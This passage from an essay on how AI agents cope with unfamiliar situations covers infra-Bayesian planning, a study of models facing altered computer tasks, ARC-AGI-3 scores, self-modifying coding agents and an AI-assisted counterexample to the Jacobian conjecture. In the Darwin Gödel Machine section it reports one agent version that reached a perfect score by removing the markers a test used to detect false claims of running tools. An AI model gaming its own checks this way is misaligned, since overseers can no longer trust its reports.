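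Practising in a simulator does not help with the two doors unless the simulator contains the right building. If the designer programs in both buildings because nobody knows which is real, the robot will still have to guess when it arrives, however long it practises. A simulator is built on the designer's assumptions about the world, so it will lack any trap the designer did not think of.

An agent can also take only actions that it can probably reverse, or that lead to states similar to ones it has already seen. The robot could push an empty trolley through the left door and listen for a crash. At worst it would lose the trolley, but it has to know already that stairs that damage a trolley would also damage a robot. Cohen and colleagues compare such protection to the way parents make a child's surroundings safe to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck, which requires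 the parents to know beforehand which falls could break a neck.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent with nobody to ask and no reliable model can choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Infra-Bayesian theory, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, develops this idea for agents that learn. The choice between two levers with uncertain probabilities was a simple case. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a single probability to everything that might happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set *H* of environments, and the agent chooses the policy *π* that achieves

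max(*π*) min(*μ* in *H*) of the expected reward of *π* in *μ*.

Suppose the robot thinks the probability that the offices are behind the right door is between 0.3 and 0.9. It can also stay in the lobby, where it earns 0.55 a day. Over 1,000 days, going right earns 300 in the worst case and going left earns 100. Choosing a door by coin toss earns 500 whatever the probability, and no other way of randomizing between the doors has a better worst case. The lobby earns 550, so the robot stays there.

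A Bayesian who settled on the middle value of 0.6 would go right and expect a reward of 600. If the true probability is 0.3, the Bayesian's expected reward is only 300. If it is 0.9, the cautious robot gives up 350 by staying in the lobby. It may also stay there forever, since it learns nothing more about the doors there.

The theory's main advantage is that a hypothesis can be true without being complete. For instance, the robot could hypothesize that lift A is always prompt on odd-numbered days and make no claim about even-numbered ones. If that is true, the robot can learn to rely on lift A on those days, however complicated the rest of the building is. More generally, if the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets and the collection of sets is learnable, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds what that set guarantees. Such an agent can cope with some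 cases in which an ordinary Bayesian would have no correct hypothesis.

The two-door example does not meet the condition that the sets are learnable. A set can contain a single environment, so "the offices are on the left" and "the offices are on the right" are both infra-Bayesian hypotheses, and the proof that no policy has low regret in both buildings still applies.

Someone also has to choose the sets. If they leave out the environment in which the lobby floor collapses, the robot plans for the wrong worst case. If every set includes an environment in which every action, even standing still, is immediately fatal, then every policy has a worst case of zero and the robot can't use the rule to choose between them.

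## Evidence from AI systems facing changed or unfamiliar tasks

An agent that plans for the worst case can still be unprepared for a change its designer left out. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested how language models cope with such a change by deliberately introducing one. The models carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

Suppose an agent solves a task by saving a file in a certain folder. The solution depends on the folder accepting new files, which the instructions don't mention. Singh and colleagues would make the folder read-only and set the same task again without mentioning the change. The agent could still succeed, for example by restoring its write permission.

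Singh and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.5 to produce many such changes. It solved the original tasks, listed the assumptions behind each solution, and altered the computer so that one of them was false. The instructions and the test for success stayed the same. The researchers kept a changed task only if the original solution failed, an adapted solution worked, and GPT-5.5 solved it at least once without a hint.

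Seven models then tried each original and changed task five times. The table shows how often they succeeded on the largest set, which has 140 pairs of tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
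| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% |

On the other two sets, the average fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Scores on the original tasks were a poor predictor of how well a model handled the changes. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 percentage points lower on the changed ones.

These figures don't show how often everyday changes would defeat an agent, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke a working solution. GPT-5.5's own result is also hard to interpret, because the changes targeted its assumptions but had to be ones it could sometimes overcome. Newer models have since replaced most of the seven models. The changes were also less novel than they might have been, since all of them were kinds of cases that had been described before. Read-only folders, for example, are often mentioned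 in the text that language models learn from.

### Noticing a change and working out what it is

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions stated the change but gave no advice about it. They measured how much of the loss this recovered:

(success when told − success when not told) / (success on the original − success when not told).

For example, an agent that falls from 90% to 60%, then reaches 81% when told what changed, recovers 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70%. The models recovered 71.7% on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. The agents could often do the adapted task once told what had changed, so most of the loss came from not knowing.

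But the agents had often noticed that something was wrong. A judge based on GPT-5.5 read the record of each attempt and marked whether the agent recognised the change, diagnosed it and revised its plan. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of attempts and revised its plan in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. Models that adapted badly stopped sooner and were more likely to repeat what had just failed, much as Schoppers's robot arm would keep pulling at a glued block.

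More computation before each action usually helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest. Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting, with 74.7%, and dropped to 70.8% at the highest.

Singh and colleagues then tried to train Qwen3-8B, a small model that solved only 7.1% of the changed tasks, to handle them better. Reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary tasks raised its success rate to 11.1%. When they replaced half of those tasks with altered versions of the other half, the rate rose to 29.5%, and success on the original test tasks also went up slightly. None of the test tasks appeared in the training. A different training method called ECHO reached 26.3% on the changed tasks after training on ordinary tasks alone, so practice with altered tasks was not the only way to improve.

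The model improved further, to 37.9%, when it had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Extra rewards for particular patterns of these labels added little, and one lowered the result to 25.1%.

The trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay fixed during the test, so the model is a fixed procedure by the definition used here. It handles a changed task by trial and error. It tries commands, reads the error messages and tries something else, and training improved how it does this.

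### Games without instructions

Singh and colleagues' agents started with a known goal. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player also has to discover the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, describes them as a more direct test of whether systems can adapt to "unknown unknowns".

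The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the original scoring. For each game, the organisers took the second-best of ten first-time human players as the standard. An agent that completed a level scored

(human actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent scored only 1%. This makes blind search nearly worthless. An earlier preview had been kinder to it, since agents could take up to 96,000 steps in a game and the number of actions only broke ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). Under a later version of the scoring, which *VISTA* (2026) describes, an agent can earn up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the person did.

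People solved all 135 games, while the best AI model at launch scored 0.37%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports an analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. Both models kept mistaking new games for old ones such as Tetris. GPT-5.5 took a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. In another game, Opus 4.7 had found by the sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to turn the container before pouring.

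Scores rose quickly after that. The table combines figures from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
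| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The setup that produced the 99.9% score also preserves the model's reasoning between moves. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol also rose sharply, from 7.8% to 38.3%, when OpenAI retained its reasoning and summarised old material instead of cutting it off.

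Both the model and its memory affect the score. Even with its reasoning retained, the older model did much worse than GPT-6 Astra in the standard setup, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the surrounding software, or "harness". The absent-minded driver problem shows the effect of memory on a small scale, because the driver would always get home if he could remember passing one exit.

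GPT-6 Astra's play also bears on whether a fixed procedure can go beyond the terms its designer gave it. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state. But it could build this shorthand from words and symbols it already had, and the games use only basic notions such as objects, numbers and shapes.

### How unfamiliar the games were

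Part of the early failure had little to do with novelty. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level of all five. It could evidently work out unknown rules when it didn't also have to interpret pictures or keep its number of moves low. The text games don't fully match the originals, because some of the original puzzles are spatial and don't translate into text.

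Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, but part of that success may have come from practice with similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on the genre, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

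With software that people had written for a game they knew, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one using the same software. We would expect this result from a list of rules for particular situations. The models that now score near 100% cannot be relying on such a list, because they do so on games that the organisers kept out of public view.

### Whether machine learning ignores the unknown

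A game has fixed rules, even if the player doesn't know them, while the outside world keeps producing new products, fashions and accidents. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning largely ignores this kind of uncertainty and that evolution does not. They call it "Knightian uncertainty", by which they mean both unknown odds and outcomes that nobody has thought of.

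Lehman and colleagues call the usual method "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect problems, add the variations they can foresee, train one policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. The mathematics behind the training typically assumes that the world will stay the same after release. An agent under strong pressure to do well learns to rely on that assumption, which can make it more fragile. They compare this to the mortgage crisis of 2007, when lenders had assumed that defaults on risky loans would not all happen at once.

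Evolution works by "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different organisms, each in effect a bet about the future, and those that fail die out. The process doesn't involve listing possible futures or assigning them probabilities. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They had no evolutionary history there, but they soon outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes.

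Lehman and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman, who rejected the idea of unquantifiable uncertainty. He thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. This may describe choices between known outcomes well, but it faces Arrow's objection that nobody considers a true innovation before it happens.

Zebra mussels are also a biased example, because we notice the species that thrive in a new place and overlook those that die on arrival. Most species that have ever lived are extinct. Even when a lineage survives, individual organisms die in huge numbers. Suppose an owner sends ten delivery robots into the building with the two unmarked doors, five through each. Whichever door leads to the stairs, five robots survive and deliveries continue. A single robot can't split itself between the doors, so the example of evolution doesn't help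 it choose one.

The ten robots don't need to choose at random either, because having different robots do different things is what protects the owner. If each tossed a coin to pick a direction, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance of losing them all. Sending robots with odd serial numbers left and those with even numbers right removes that risk.

Results since January 2025 have also weakened the case that existing methods can't cope with the unfamiliar. Lehman and colleagues doubted that larger models and cleverer training would be enough, but models built largely that way went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months. Their point about an open world still holds, because each ARC-AGI-3 game is a closed world. They describe evolution itself as an algorithm and say that nothing prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter too, so they do not conclude that algorithms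 are inadequate.

### Keeping the changes that work

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built in 2025, uses this approach on its own code. It is a programming agent whose language model stays fixed while the software around the model changes. Its ancestor, Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, could rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version makes the change and tests it:

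1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines a record of tasks it failed and proposes a change to its own code.
3. The system makes the change and tries the new version on programming tasks.
4. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it did worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first version. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's useful inventions included a tool for viewing part of a file, a record of failed attempts, and a step that generates several solutions and chooses the best.

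The archive matters because a change that lowers the score can still lead to a better version later. Some ancestors of the best version scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the system did much worse. It also did worse when they kept the archive but stopped the part that proposes changes from improving.

A useless change can pass a trial by luck. If a version has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, its measured score will typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points. That error is far too small to explain a gain of 30 points, but many of the small steps toward that gain may have been useless. A proof that a change helps doesn't depend on luck, though it is only as reliable as its axioms.

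Trials also select whatever raises the score, which may not be what the designer wanted. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop claiming it had run tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect such claims.

A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), chooses which versions to build on by how well their descendants perform, because a version that is good at programming may be bad at improving itself. In 2026, Zhang and other colleagues introduced "hyperagents", which can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. In all these systems, a fixed set of underlying instructions still runs the tests and maintains the archive.

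### One answer or many

Producing several solutions and choosing the best also helps without any self-modification. A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it always takes the most probable piece, it gives the same answer every time in principle, and asking again is pointless. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, each attempt can be different. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* succeeds is

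1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 10%, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and colleagues, measured how repeated attempts affect a model's success rate on a set of SWE-bench tasks. The model solved 15.9% of the tasks in one attempt, and 56% when it had 250 attempts and each task's tests could identify a correct one. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

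If every task had had a 15.9% chance of success per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model evidently had almost no chance on many of the tasks, and repeated attempts did little for those. A random search can succeed quickly only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability, which depends on its training.

Trial and error also needs a way to recognise success. Brown and colleagues had a small model answer mathematics problems, and increased the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from about 83% to 98%. But choosing an answer by majority vote, or with another model that scored the answers, produced a correct choice for only about 40% of the problems, even as the number of answers grew.

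These results show that varied attempts and a reliable check are useful. The attempts probably do not need to be truly random, because pseudorandom numbers from the fixed seeds 1 to 250 should normally work just as well.

Many of the best entries in the ARC competitions also try varied solutions and check them, but in a more directed way than Brown's 250 independent attempts. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top systems of 2025 proposed solutions, checked them against feedback, and revised them until the solutions stopped changing. Such a system can use each failure to choose its next attempt.

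### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, an AI system helped find something that mathematicians had missed for 87 years. The result is a good test of the claim that algorithms can't discover anything truly new. Roli and colleagues' argument about new uses of objects supports that claim.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, different inputs that are close enough together have different outputs. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the map, so no two inputs have the same output, however far apart they are.

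The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the following map, which *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) sets out:

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, at (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so *f*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

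In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) promptly verified by computer that a map is a counterexample to the conjecture. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The conjecture is false in every dimension above two, and the two-dimensional case is still open.

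In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials in three variables, with the same degrees as those in the counterexample, have 239 coefficients. If each coefficient can be any whole number from −12 to 12, the range this example needs, there are about 10^334 maps to try. Some of the others are also counterexamples, but a blind search would still need extraordinary luck to find one.

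The rules of algebra already implied the example, as a defender of Roli and colleagues could reply, but those rules also implied everything people have discovered about polynomials.

The mathematics turned out to be simple, but that seems a weak reason to play down the discovery. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could have reached such an example with very elementary methods and no AI. But van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, and he found this route only after seeing the answer. Knowing that a counterexample existed also made it much easier to find more. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes how other mathematicians found an infinite family of them within a day and a geometric explanation within four days.

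*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might have a small counterexample. The model produced a counterexample with four variables without further help. After seeing it, Claude Fable 5 found one with three.

The discovery has limits as evidence about novel situations. People chose the question, so the discovery doesn't rebut Jaeger's point that the goals of AI systems come from outside. The problem can also be stated exactly and an answer checked quickly, unlike a tenant's request to keep a parcel secret. And although the map was new, it could be stated using existing concepts. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team is developing ARC-AGI-4, a test planned for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known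 ones.

### Separating the ingredients

The systems in these studies combine trained weights, search, feedback and, in most cases, random choice. None of the studies varies each of these while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

Some comparisons change only one thing about a system. Telling an agent about a read-only folder gives it more information, and keeping GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves changes its memory. Neither changes the weights. Removing the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine changes how it searches, but the language model still generates every idea.

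Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, come closest to removing the trained weights. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network and uses evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public tasks on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with still pictures, for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with a neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. So a search without trained weights can solve some new puzzles, including some that a trained network misses. However, Case and Danger wrote pattern-matchers that recognise basic features of the puzzles, so they supplied by hand some of the knowledge that a network gets from training.

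None of these studies isolated the effect of chance. A direct test would run the same agent many times on the same games, first with fresh random numbers and then with pseudorandom numbers from seeds fixed in advance. The games do not react to the seeds, so the average scores should be the same.
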